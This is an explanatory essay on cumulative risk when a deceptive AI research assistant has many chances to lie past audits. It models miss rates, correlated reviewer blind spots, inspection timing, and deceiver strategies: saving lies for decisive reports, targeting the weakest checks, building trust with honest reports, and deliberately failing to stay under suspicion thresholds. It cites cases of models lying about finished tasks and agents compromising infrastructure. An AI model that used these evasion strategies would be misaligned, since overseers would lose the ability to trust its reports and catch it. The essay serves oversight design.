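# Cumulative risk when a deceiver gets many small opportunities to mislead

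## What is the problem, and what terms does it need?

Cumulative deception risk is the chance that someone with many opportunities to lie eventually gets enough lies past a checker to cause serious harm. Auditors and computer security staff have long faced versions of this problem. It now also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies give AI systems long stretches of work that people can only partly check.

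Suppose a company that builds AI systems uses one of them as a research assistant. Over a year, the assistant writes 5,000 reports on what an experiment found, how a training run went or whether a safety test found a problem. Most of them matter little. In one, the assistant writes that the company's next model showed no sign of dangerous behaviour in testing, and the company releases the model because of that result. If the assistant knew this was false, that one lie can lead to disaster even if the other 4,999 reports are honest.

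The case is invented, but much of it is close to ordinary practice. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, while people still decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a safety study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults of language models, including deception. The agents' best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours.

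The UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-written safety research could add up to an assessment that looks convincing but is badly wrong. Other sciences usually recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them, but here the company may release the dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

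### Who has to succeed every time?

Two intuitions about such cases conflict. The better known comes from the IRA. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get lucky' only once* quotes what the group told the British government after the 1984 Brighton bombing failed to kill Margaret Thatcher: "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always." On this view, the company must catch every harmful lie, while the assistant needs only one to slip through, so the company looks almost certain to lose over 5,000 reports.

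*Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (TaoSecurity, 2009), by the computer security specialist Richard Bejtlich, contrasts this intuition with its opposite. The familiar defender's dilemma is that an intruder who breaks into one machine has usually compromised the whole organisation. The intruder's dilemma is that intruders leave traces, and the defender needs to notice only one to start a response. This dilemma gets worse as the intrusion spreads, because every further machine is another chance of discovery. An assistant that would lose the company's trust after one exposed lie is in the intruder's position, because it has to get away with every lie it tells.

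Each intuition is right in some situations, depending on two facts. The first is the decisive number, K, which is how many undetected lies it takes to cause the unacceptable outcome. The second is what happens after a lie is caught. Detection is terminal if one caught lie ends the deceiver's access. Otherwise, detection blocks only that lie, and the deceiver can try again.

Suppose K is 1 and getting caught blocks only that lie. The assistant can then keep trying until one lie gets through, which fits the first intuition. Now suppose the company releases a model only after thirty separate tests, so the assistant must falsify thirty reports, and the company stops using the assistant after one caught lie. The second intuition fits this case well, because the assistant must escape thirty checks in a row, and each further lie multiplies its chance of success by the chance of escaping one check.

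In the first mixed case, K is 1 and detection is terminal. The assistant gets a single gamble at a time it chooses, and the company's safety depends on its check of that one report. In the second, K is 30 and detection is not terminal. Being caught slows the assistant down, but it can still reach thirty successes if the series is long enough.

Terminal detection is a strong assumption, because the overseer has to catch the deceiver before the harm occurs and then act on the catch. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company says it shut down a service that its training runs relied on, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by early September the company was rolling out a new model, GPT-6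 Astra. The incident was a break-in rather than a lie, but it suggests that catching a valuable system might lead to a suspension and then a return under tighter rules, which is somewhere between the two cases.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend), drew a related distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. A setting is low-stakes if no small number of decisions can do serious harm, so only average behaviour over a long period matters. Christiano also stated this idea as a formal bound on total loss. A setting is high-stakes if a few decisions can do serious harm, as the one report on the next model can.

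### What counts as a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. The most widely accepted definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions: a person makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to someone, and intends the addressee to believe it. A lie in this sense can be true by accident. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He means to send them to the wrong place, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

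For a company that relies on research reports, a lie is a false statement that its maker believes is false. This definition excludes statements that the maker believes are false but that happen to be true, because they pose little risk to the company. It also doesn't require an intent to deceive, because the company cannot observe intentions. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of methods for detecting sabotage by language models, uses the similar term "knowing falsehood" and sets aside both deceptive intent and statements that are true but misleading. Belief is also hard to establish. One of the study's criteria counts a model as believing a statement if the model predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without having learned the statement as true.

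An assistant that reports a false result in good faith has made an error. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. At one point, agents mistook thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, for a research finding and plotted them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two AI systems that carry out whole research projects and found subtler errors of the same sort, such as test data leaking into training. Readers can easily overlook these errors in the finished paper, but access to the logs and code made them far easier to find.

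Experiments can distinguish lying from error. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), researchers asked a language model questions and counted its wrong answers as hallucination, the usual word for a model's errors. They then gave the model a reason to answer falsely, such as the role of a salesperson who must make the sale no matter what, and counted untrue answers to questions it could answer correctly as lies. Models also tell plain lies in ordinary work. Bowkis and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29 percent of samples.

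Deception and honest error affect cumulative risk differently because a deceiver can choose when to mislead. Honest errors fall where the work is hard, while a deceiver can save its lies for the reports that matter most or are checked least carefully. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, training a system to win human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so honest errors may also be concentrated where checks are weak.

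A deceiver can also mislead by omission, without saying anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. The research assistant palters if it correctly reports that the new model passed forty safety tests but leaves out the forty-first. Even a check that catches every false statement would miss this.

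An AI system may not need omissions to steer a decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with the help of an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several choices, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who did not know about the coin flips, followed the agent in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings alone predicted 82 percent of the final recommendations. A company that eliminated the risk from lies would still be open to this kind of influence.

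### The quantities

An opportunity is one decision or statement in which the deceiver could lie. The other quantities depend on this definition. The values below are made up for the opening case.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | number of opportunities | how many times the deceiver could lie | 5,000 reports |
| f | audit fraction | share of decisions that the overseer checks at all | 0.2, or 1,000 reports |
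| d | detection rate | probability that the check catches a lie, given that the deceiver tells it and the overseer checks it | 0.9 |
| m | miss rate | 1 − d | 0.1 |
| K | decisive number | undetected lies needed for the unacceptable outcome | 1 false safety result |
| ε (epsilon) | accepted risk | highest total risk that the overseer will accept | 0.01 |

Total risk is the probability that the unacceptable outcome happens at any point in the series. The company wants to keep this risk at or below ε over the whole year of reports, so a good detection rate on a single report does not show whether it meets that limit.

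The company also cannot raise d simply by flagging more decisions, because some of them would be honest. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest decisions that a check wrongly flags. At a rate of 2 percent, reviewers would flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest reports, and somebody would have to repeat those experiments. The rate can be far higher in real checks. In the experiment that Maier describes, AI referees who saw only the text of a study caught the flaw in 11 of 16 drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Those were flaws and not known lies, but an objection from such a referee gives an editor very little information. The oversight budget is the amount of checking that the company can do, measured in reviews, expert hours or tolerated false alarms.

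The detection rate can also change after someone measures it. AI companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes as it works. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that this method is becoming less reliable. Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any.

### The probability

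The chance that something does not happen is 1 minus the chance that it does. This is called the rule of complements. For example, a check that catches a lie with probability 0.9 has a miss rate of 0.1. The rule is also useful for a long series of lies, because the chance that at least one gets through is 1 minus the chance that none do, and the chance that none do is usually easier to calculate.

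Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their probabilities. If the company picks reports to check at random, its choice is independent of whether a report is false. It therefore checks a given false report and catches the lie with probability f × d = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the lie escapes with probability 0.82.

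The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances, whether or not the events are independent. Suppose the assistant tells 20 lies and each has a 1 percent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one gets through is at most 20 percent. If the lies get through or fail independently, the exact figure is 18.2 percent, and if they all get through or fail together, it is 1 percent. The bound holds in every case, but it is sometimes far too high, and it is useless once the sum passes 1. A company can also use it to set a limit on the risk from each report. With K at 1, holding that risk to 1 in 500,000 keeps the total risk over 5,000 reports to at most 1 percent.

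Independence is often a poor assumption. Suppose two reviewers read the same false report, and each has a 10 percent chance of missing the lie. If their misses are independent, both miss it 1 percent of the time. Without independence, the figure can be anything from 0 to 10 percent. It reaches 10 percent if all their misses come from a shared blind spot, a kind of lie that both miss every time. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would not lower the figure.

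There is particular reason to doubt that AI reviewers are independent, since many are copies or close relatives of one another. In Maier's account, many of the 936 agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots. All 21 set-ups of text-only AI judges failed a simple test that compared real text with the same words scrambled, so counting them as 21 independent safeguards would have been a serious mistake.

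The same problem affects the evidence behind a release decision. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving some reason to think that the next model is not scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If we treat the papers as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But if they all rest on one theory of how such models behave, and that theory is wrong, they all fail together. Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal this dependence, because a group can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, knowing whether one of the events "the first coin lands heads", "the second lands heads" and "the two coins match" happened doesn't help you guess whether another did, but if you know about any two, you can work out the third.

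## How do detection rates compound over many decisions?

Take first the situation in the IRA's remark, where one undetected lie is enough and a catch only blocks that lie. Suppose 100 of the research assistant's reports could each get a dangerous model released, the assistant lies in all of them, and the company's check misses any given lie with probability m = 0.01. If the catches are independent, the company catches the first two lies with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and all 100 with probability 0.99^100, which is about 0.37. By the rule of complements, at least one lie gets through with probability 0.63. For n lies:

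total risk = 1 − (1 − m)^n

At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of lies, from 1 percent after one lie to 9.6 percent after ten. It passes 50 percent at the 69th lie and 95 percent at the 299th. A better check only delays this growth. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent, the risk passes 50 percent at the 693rd lie, and any miss rate above zero brings it close to 100 percent in a long enough series. If the company checks only a random fraction f of the reports, 1 − fd replaces m. That value was 0.82 in the opening case, so the chance that at least one of three such lies goes undetected would be 99 percent.

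Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the same arithmetic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate the risk that a language model will give dangerous answers. A model that refuses a request for chemical weapon instructions nearly every time may still answer it occasionally, with a probability that depends on the wording. To get the risk of at least one dangerous answer during deployment, they multiply the probabilities of a safe response to each request and subtract the product from 1. Developers typically test on hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day, so an answer that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

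If the assistant needs several undetected lies and each catch still blocks only one lie, the danger comes later but more suddenly. Suppose it needs 30 and the check misses 10 percent of lies. The probability that it has succeeded at least 30 times is less than 2 percent after 200 lies, a little over half after 300, and about 96 percent after 400. If K is the number of successes needed and m is the miss rate, the turning point is near K/m lies, here 300, because the expected number of successes reaches K at that point.

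The cumulative risk also depends on whether a catch wipes out earlier progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate this risk for AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose an agent needs K successes in n attempts, and m is the miss rate, the chance that an attempt goes uncaught. When successes are rare, the agent's chance of completing the task is about (nm)^K / K! if it keeps its progress after a failure (K! is K × (K − 1) × … × 1), and about n × m^K if each failure sends it back to the start. For two lies, 20 attempts and a 1 percent miss rate, the exact chance is 1.7 percent if the agent keeps its progress and 0.2 percent if it has to start over. A company could get the lower figure by throwing out the assistant's earlier reports after every catch and repeating that work.

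### When one catch ends the series

Now suppose that one catch ends the assistant's access and that it needs K undetected lies. It has no reason to tell more than K, and every one of them has to pass:

total risk = m^K

A check that catches only 10 percent of lies can still protect the company well, because the probability that 50 lies all pass is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If the assistant needs K lies to succeed, having more than K opportunities doesn't help it. The company's protection depends roughly on the product of K and d, the share of lies it catches, so catching 1 percent of 500 lies is nearly as good as catching 10 percent of 50.

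Random checks are much more likely to catch a deceiver who lies many times than one who lies once. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which proposes a way to audit records that their owner keeps private, gives figures for an auditor who opens each record with probability 0.10. The auditor has a 10 percent chance of opening a lone fabricated record, but a more than 99 percent chance of opening at least one of fifty. Detection rates are lower if reviewers sometimes fail to recognise the fabrications they open.

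A detection rate can refer to one check or to a whole series. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a study of how inspectors could find hidden computing clusters, distinguishes the probability d that one visit to the right site finds the cluster from a 95 percent detection goal for a two-year campaign. It treats visits as independent, so two visits to the site both miss the cluster with probability (1 − d)^2. If each visit succeeds half the time, five visits find the cluster with probability 97 percent. But some of the causes of failure it lists would probably carry over between visits. For example, an inspector who mistakes disguised racks for ordinary servers may well do so again.

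AI developers use this kind of argument too. In its February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that the model still made ordinary mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files. The company took this as indirect evidence that the model wasn't reliable enough to hide secret goals through many tests and monitored conversations. The argument works only if each test has a real chance of exposing the goal, because even a model that is careless with files could pass a hundred tests that were unlikely to reveal anything.

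### The race between a catch and a decisive lie

Often nobody knows K in advance. The assistant may misstate one result after another without knowing which misstatement will change a release decision. Suppose the company catches each lie with probability d and then ends the assistant's access, while an uncaught lie is decisive with probability q. Each lie then has three possible outcomes:

- The company catches it, with probability d.
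- It is decisive, with probability (1 − d)q.
- It passes without being decisive, with probability (1 − d)(1 − q), and the assistant can lie again.

Let W be the assistant's chance of winning if it can go on as long as it likes. It wins either at once or after an indecisive lie that leaves it where it started, so W = (1 − d)q + (1 − d)(1 − q)W. Solving for W gives:

W = (1 − d)q / (d + (1 − d)q)

With q = 0.01 and d = 0.5, this is 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1 percent. With d = 0.05 it is 0.0095 / 0.0595, or about 16 percent.

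A limit on the number of lies lowers these figures. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, derives the general formula for AI agents that may overstep their approved limits. In this section's notation, the chance of winning within n lies is W × [1 − (1 − h)^n], where h = d + (1 − d)q is the chance that a given lie ends the race, through either detection or success. At d = 0.05, the risk is 7 percent after ten lies and 15 percent after fifty, and never exceeds 16 percent. If the company accepts a total risk of 1 percent, the 50 percent check keeps the risk within that level for a series of any length, but the 5 percent check fails to do so from the second lie onward.

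In this model, a catch counts only if it stops the assistant. Bouke points out that a monitor that only observes does not change the race. If the company logs every lie but never acts on the log, the effective value of d is zero, and the assistant eventually wins.

Putting the average number of lies the assistant needs into m^K underestimates the risk, because most of the risk comes from cases where an early lie, perhaps the third or the tenth, is decisive. With q = 0.01, the assistant needs 100 uncaught lies on average. At d = 0.05, the chance that 100 lies all pass is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent, compared with the 16 percent chance calculated from the race.

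If q = 1, every uncaught lie is decisive and the formula reduces to 1 − d. The first lie is either caught or succeeds, so a check that catches 90 percent of lies leaves a 10 percent risk whether the assistant writes ten reports or ten thousand. A deceiver who can recognise opportunities where an uncaught lie would be decisive has little reason to lie in smaller ones. In its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted that most of the harm from undermining important research may come from rare opportunities with unusually large effects, although many small actions could also add up to a catastrophe.

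Detection after the decisive lie is still useful if the company can undo the result by withdrawing the model. If it can't, only earlier detection helps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, and the arithmetic supports that separation.

A company may run many copies of the assistant at once. If a catch stops only the copy that lied and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of N copies wins is 1 − (1 − W)^N, where W is each copy's chance of winning. For a hundred copies with a 1 percent chance each, that is 63 percent, the same as for a hundred blocked lies with a 1 percent miss rate. If the copies are not independent, the chance can range from 1 percent to almost 100 percent. To keep the benefit of terminal detection, the company has to stop every copy when it catches one.

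### Choosing the weakest check

The calculations above assume every lie has the same chance of going undetected, but real checks vary. One reviewer may be an expert and another may be in a hurry. If the deceiver can tell which checks are weak, the average miss rate understates the danger.

Suppose the miss rates for 1,000 reports follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 percent, so low rates are common and high ones quickly become rare. The share of reports with a miss rate above x is e^(−x/0.01). About 37 percent of reports have a miss rate above 1 percent, 0.7 percent have one above 5 percent, and one in 22,000 has one above 10 percent. The highest miss rate among the 1,000 reports should be near the level that only one report in 1,000 exceeds, which is 0.01 × ln 1,000, or 6.9 percent. Its exact expected value is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 7.5 percent.

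A decisive lie succeeds 1 percent of the time in a random report and 7.5 percent of the time in the most weakly checked report. The number of opportunities therefore matters even when a single lie is decisive, because a longer series contains weaker checks. The growth is slow in this example, where each tenfold increase in reports adds about 2.3 percentage points. If the assistant needs two lies and being caught once ends its access, using the two weakest checks gives it about a 0.5 percent chance of success, compared with 0.01 percent at the average rate.

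The exponential distribution is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the few worst checks. If reviewers never open one report in 1,000, the highest miss rate is 100 percent, though the average barely changes. When a catch only blocks the lie, a deceiver doesn't need to know which report will go unread, since it can lie in every report and will eventually reach that one.

A company could try to estimate its worst miss rate from a smaller test. Jones and colleagues did something similar for dangerous answers. They found that the highest probability of a dangerous answer among n requests rises in a regular way as n grows, and they used the ten highest values in a small sample to predict the highest value in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict misuse risks for 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating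 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that the worst of n new requests exceeds a chosen threshold. In the exponential example, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 miss rates is above 10 percent is about 4 percent. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision, and both methods assume that the test sample resembles the later cases.

AI systems' ability to find weak checks is uncertain. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt secret side tasks only when it was confident of escaping notice. In one set of tests, the model attempted a single task and escaped notice about 35 percent of the time, well above its usual rate. In another set, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably pick good moments, but also that these tests did not closely match the situations that most worried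 the company.

### Shared blind spots

Multiplying miss rates also assumes that misses are independent. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the company's check never catches the kind of lie the assistant tells, perhaps because reviewers cannot see the raw data. Otherwise, the check catches half of these lies. The assistant needs to tell 20 of them and loses access if one is caught.

The check has a 0.05 probability of being unable to detect any of the 20 lies, in which case they all pass. Otherwise it catches each lie with probability 0.5, and all 20 pass with probability 0.5^20, about one in a million. The total probability that all 20 pass is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^20, or almost exactly 5 percent.

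A company that tested the check on single lies would find an average detection rate of 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5 percent, and a miss rate of 52.5 percent. If it assumed independence, it would calculate the chance that 20 lies all pass as 0.525^20, or about 2.5 in a million, which is too low by a factor of roughly 20,000. More single-lie tests would make the 52.5 percent figure more precise without revealing this error. To find it, the company would have to try several lies of the same kind and see whether they all pass.

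If b is the probability of a blind spot and m is the miss rate when the check works, the probability that all K lies go undetected is b + (1 − b)m^K. This cannot fall below b, however many lies the assistant has to tell. Each undetected lie is also evidence of a blind spot. If b is 5 percent and m is 50 percent, five undetected lies raise the probability of a blind spot to 63 percent, and the sixth lie then passes with probability 81 percent. An assistant that can see which of its lies succeed can draw the same inference and continue lying with more confidence.

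According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, multiplying is still safe if the chance of success at each step stays at or below the assumed rate, whatever has happened before. An average rate doesn't guarantee this. In their counterexample, a hidden factor is present with probability r and makes every attempt succeed, so two successes in a row have probability r rather than r^2. Without a condition like this, the chance that all K lies pass can be as high as m, the chance that a single lie passes. For 50 lies and a 10 percent detection rate, that is 90 percent, compared with 0.5 percent under independence.

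When one undetected lie is enough and a catch only blocks that lie, dependence between outcomes lowers the risk, as in the earlier example where 20 lies all get through or all fail. But this helps only if the assistant sticks to one kind of lie. If it can try 20 kinds, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being a kind the check always misses, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one kind always works.

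More reviewers help only if they miss different things. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that versions of a program written by separate teams do not fail independently, and that theorists attributed this to inputs that are hard for every team. In the paper's own, more extreme example, two supposedly separate ways of processing a satellite catalogue used the same table of status codes, so comparing their results could never expose an error in the table.

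Majority voting can amplify a shared fault. Suppose a panel of three reviewers approves a report if at least two of them do. If each reviewer independently misses a lie 5 percent of the time, the panel misses it 0.7 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same corrupted document and that raises each one's miss rate to 90 percent, the panel misses the lie 97 percent of the time. In simulations of panels like this, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) found that shared faults raised the approval rate for unsafe tasks from at most 1.3 percent to between 82 and 99.6 percent.

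Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that two copies of one AI model failed together on 90 percent of the tasks where either failed. Different models can also share a weakness if they read the same material, as the payment monitors did in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026).

The table below lists the formulas. The first four rows assume independence and equal miss rates, and μ in the fifth is the average miss rate.

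| Situation | Total risk | Effect of more opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| A catch only blocks the lie; one success is enough | 1 − (1 − m)^n | Risk rises towards 1 |
| One catch ends access; the deceiver needs K lies | m^K | None beyond K |
| Race between a catch and a decisive lie | At most (1 − d)q / (d + (1 − d)q) | Risk rises to this ceiling |
| Race in which every uncaught lie is decisive (q = 1) | 1 − d | None |
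| One decisive lie at the weakest of n checks, with exponential miss rates | About μ × (ln n + 0.58) | Risk rises slowly |
| One catch ends access; the check may have a shared blind spot | b + (1 − b)m^K | None beyond K; risk never falls below b |

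## When would a patient deceiver lie, and how should inspections be timed?

A deceiver that would lose its access if caught in one lie has a reason to wait. If the research assistant lies about a minor result and the company catches it, the assistant can no longer lie about whether the next model is safe. Timing also matters for the company, because it can check only some of the reports and the assistant may learn when the checks come.

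### Waiting for high stakes

In war and espionage, governments face the same choice as the assistant. A double agent, a cracked code or a sudden change of routine can surprise an enemy, but using it risks revealing it. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should take that risk and when it should wait for a more important event.

He drew on the British double-cross system of the Second World War. British intelligence turned German spies into double agents, who sent many true reports to keep Germany's trust. In 1944 these agents helped convince German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais, not in Normandy. An earlier lie about a lesser operation might have exposed them. But waiting was also risky, because the Germans could have uncovered the agents even if they had told no lies.

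In Axelrod's solution, the government waits until the stakes reach a threshold and then acts. He illustrates this with a die game in which each roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on any roll earns $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or more, which earns $8.25, while a player who waits for a six loses $3.

A simpler version shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose the assistant can lie only once, and the stakes of each report are a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The assistant sees the stakes of each report before deciding whether to lie. Each time it stays honest, there is a probability s that it keeps its chance to lie and a probability 1 − s that it loses that chance, perhaps because the company replaces it with another model.

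Let V be the value of waiting. The assistant should lie if the stakes are above V and wait if they are below. They are below V with probability V, and waiting is then worth V. They are above V with probability 1 − V, and lying then gains (1 + V)/2 on average. A fresh report is therefore worth V × V + (1 − V)(1 + V)/2, which simplifies to (1 + V²)/2. Since the assistant reaches the next report with probability s:

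V = s(1 + V²)/2

The solution is V = (1 − √(1 − s²))/s. For s = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.63, so the assistant lies as soon as it gets a report in the top 37 percent. The threshold rises to 0.87 for s = 0.99 and 0.96 for s = 0.999, so the assistant can wait longer when its position is safer.

In practice, the stakes probably vary far more from report to report. Suppose one report in 1,000 decides a release, and a lie in it is worth 1,000 times as much as a lie in an ordinary report. At s = 0.99, an assistant that passes up a lie in an ordinary report has only about a 9 percent chance of ever lying in a decisive one. Waiting is still the better strategy, because a 9 percent chance at a lie worth 1,000 ordinary lies is worth about 90 ordinary lies.

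Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to means that can work more than once, such as an unknown flaw in a computer system that an attacker can exploit until someone repairs it. They define stealth as the probability that the means survives use, and persistence as the probability that it survives a period of waiting. The one-lie version above has zero stealth and a persistence of s. In one of their examples, a die again sets the stakes, persistence is 0.8, and gains lose 10 percent of their value with each period of delay. The best policy is then to wait for a three or more if stealth is 0.1, but to act on every roll if it is 0.8. They conclude that low stealth, high persistence and rare events with very large stakes all favour patience.

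Better detection therefore lowers stealth, so a patient deceiver tells fewer lies and saves them for more important reports. The deceiver is still worse off. In the die example, the means of deception is worth 12.5 at a stealth of 0.8 and only 4.3 at 0.1. But a company that sees fewer lies after improving its checks cannot conclude that the remaining danger has fallen by the same proportion.

The evidence that real attackers follow such a rule is thin. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They infer that the worm's persistence was low because it relied on four unknown flaws. This fits its prompt use. Chinese industrial espionage went ahead even though the stakes were not especially high, and Axelrod and Iliev suggest the attackers may have expected low persistence or high stealth. If analysts estimate these quantities after the event, the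 model can fit almost any timing.

A company could lower persistence by replacing its assistants often. At s = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.27 and the assistant's expected gain at the start falls to 0.54, compared with 0.88 at s = 0.99. But if every replacement is also a deceiver, the company gets a series of smaller lies instead of one large one. That is better only if the smaller lies do little harm or help the company discover the problem.

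### Honesty that builds trust

A deceiver can use honest reports to make a later lie more believable. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. Only the other person's actions can show whether they are reliable, so people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even a hostile adviser therefore has a reason to be accurate for a while. The theory also describes when the adviser benefits from exploiting that credibility.

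A long honest record may therefore be weak evidence of how the assistant will behave in the most important decision. Suppose the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant is honest, a 5 percent chance that it is an impatient deceiver and a 5 percent chance that it is a patient one. The impatient deceiver lies now and then, and the company has a 0.5 percent chance of catching it in any given report. The patient one never lies in minor reports. An impatient deceiver would get through 1,000 minor reports uncaught with probability 0.995^1,000, or 0.7 percent, so a clean record almost rules it out. But a patient deceiver would have the same clean record as an honest assistant. The probability that the assistant is a patient deceiver rises slightly, from 5 to 5.3 percent, and a million more clean reports would leave it at 5.3 percent.

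An honest record is better evidence if a deceiver would have to give up more to keep it. Suppose the company is 80 percent sure that the assistant is honest and will act on a release report only if it is at least 90 percent sure. If deceivers never lied in minor reports, a clean record would leave the company at 80 percent. It would not act on the release report, so deceivers would gain nothing by waiting and might as well take the small gains from lying in minor reports. If they all did that, a clean record would prove honesty, and a deceiver would again have reason to wait. In equilibrium, a deceiver stays honest in minor reports with probability 4/9, and a clean record raises the company's confidence to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 4/9), or 90 percent. The 90 percent requirement therefore leads more than half of deceivers to reveal themselves early.

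People may be less careful than this. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had some participants send messages to others over several periods, one of which counted for more than the rest. About a quarter of the time, senders with a motive to deceive told the truth until this key period and then lied. This tactic earned more on average than the others observed. Most receivers who had not yet seen a lie were no more cautious in the key period than before. Neither senders nor receivers behaved as the standard theory of rational play predicts. A model in which three quarters of participants reason only coarsely about how others behave fits the results better.

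A deceiver that needs many small successes has to manage suspicion over time. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) models a player who gains each time he acts on secret information. His opponent treats each success as evidence that he knows too much, and she ends the relationship once her estimate of his success rate passes a fixed threshold. If the threshold is one in five, a patient enough player settles into failing on purpose four times for every success, and she never cuts him off. A very impatient player succeeds until she stops him. A player with patience between these extremes may do best to fail a few times, succeed twice more and then let her end the relationship.

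A company that dismisses an assistant only when its rate of wrong results exceeds a known limit may create a similar allowance. A patient deceiver could keep its lies within the limit and pass them off as honest mistakes. Wang acknowledges that the opponent in the model follows her rule mechanically, and that a real opponent would probably notice such a regular pattern of failures and successes.

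*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) examines whether a patient deceiver leaves a pattern, and models the deceiver as a predator approaching its prey through a noisy forest. If the prey is unsuspecting, the predator may move only when the forest is already making noise, which leaves no trace. Otherwise it also moves during silences, and the extra noise comes in patterns that differ from chance. In the equilibria the paper focuses on, some streaks of noise become more likely to continue the longer they last. A company that looks for unusual runs of errors might therefore find a deceiver that adds errors of its own, but it would miss one whose lies exactly match the pattern of honest mistakes.

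### Why inspections should be hard to predict

In the 1960s the mathematician Melvin Dresher studied the inspector's side of the problem for arms control treaties. In his game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and a violator who can count them chooses when, if ever, to break the treaty. An inspection in the same period always catches the violation and ends the game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives an explicit solution to a more general version.

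The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The violator gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for none, and the inspector gets the opposite. If the violator knows which period will be inspected, he violates in the other one and gets +1, so the inspector has to choose the period at random. The table gives the violator's payoffs.

| | Violator acts in period 1 | Violator waits |
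|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks period 1 | −1 | +1, because period 2 is unchecked |
| Inspector saves the check | +1 | 0, because the inspector will check period 2 |

Let p be the probability that the inspector checks the first period. A violator who acts at once gets −p + (1 − p), or 1 − 2p, on average. One who waits gets p on average. The inspector does best by setting p = 1/3, which makes the two equal, so the violator averages 1/3 whichever he chooses. A similar calculation shows that the violator should act in the first period with probability 1/3. Unpredictable timing reduces his expected payoff from 1 to 1/3.

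When both sides play this way, the violator succeeds in 4/9 of games, the inspector catches him in 1/9, and nothing happens in the remaining 4/9. The value of the game is 4/9 − 1/9 = 1/3, which is lower than the 44 percent total risk of a successful violation.

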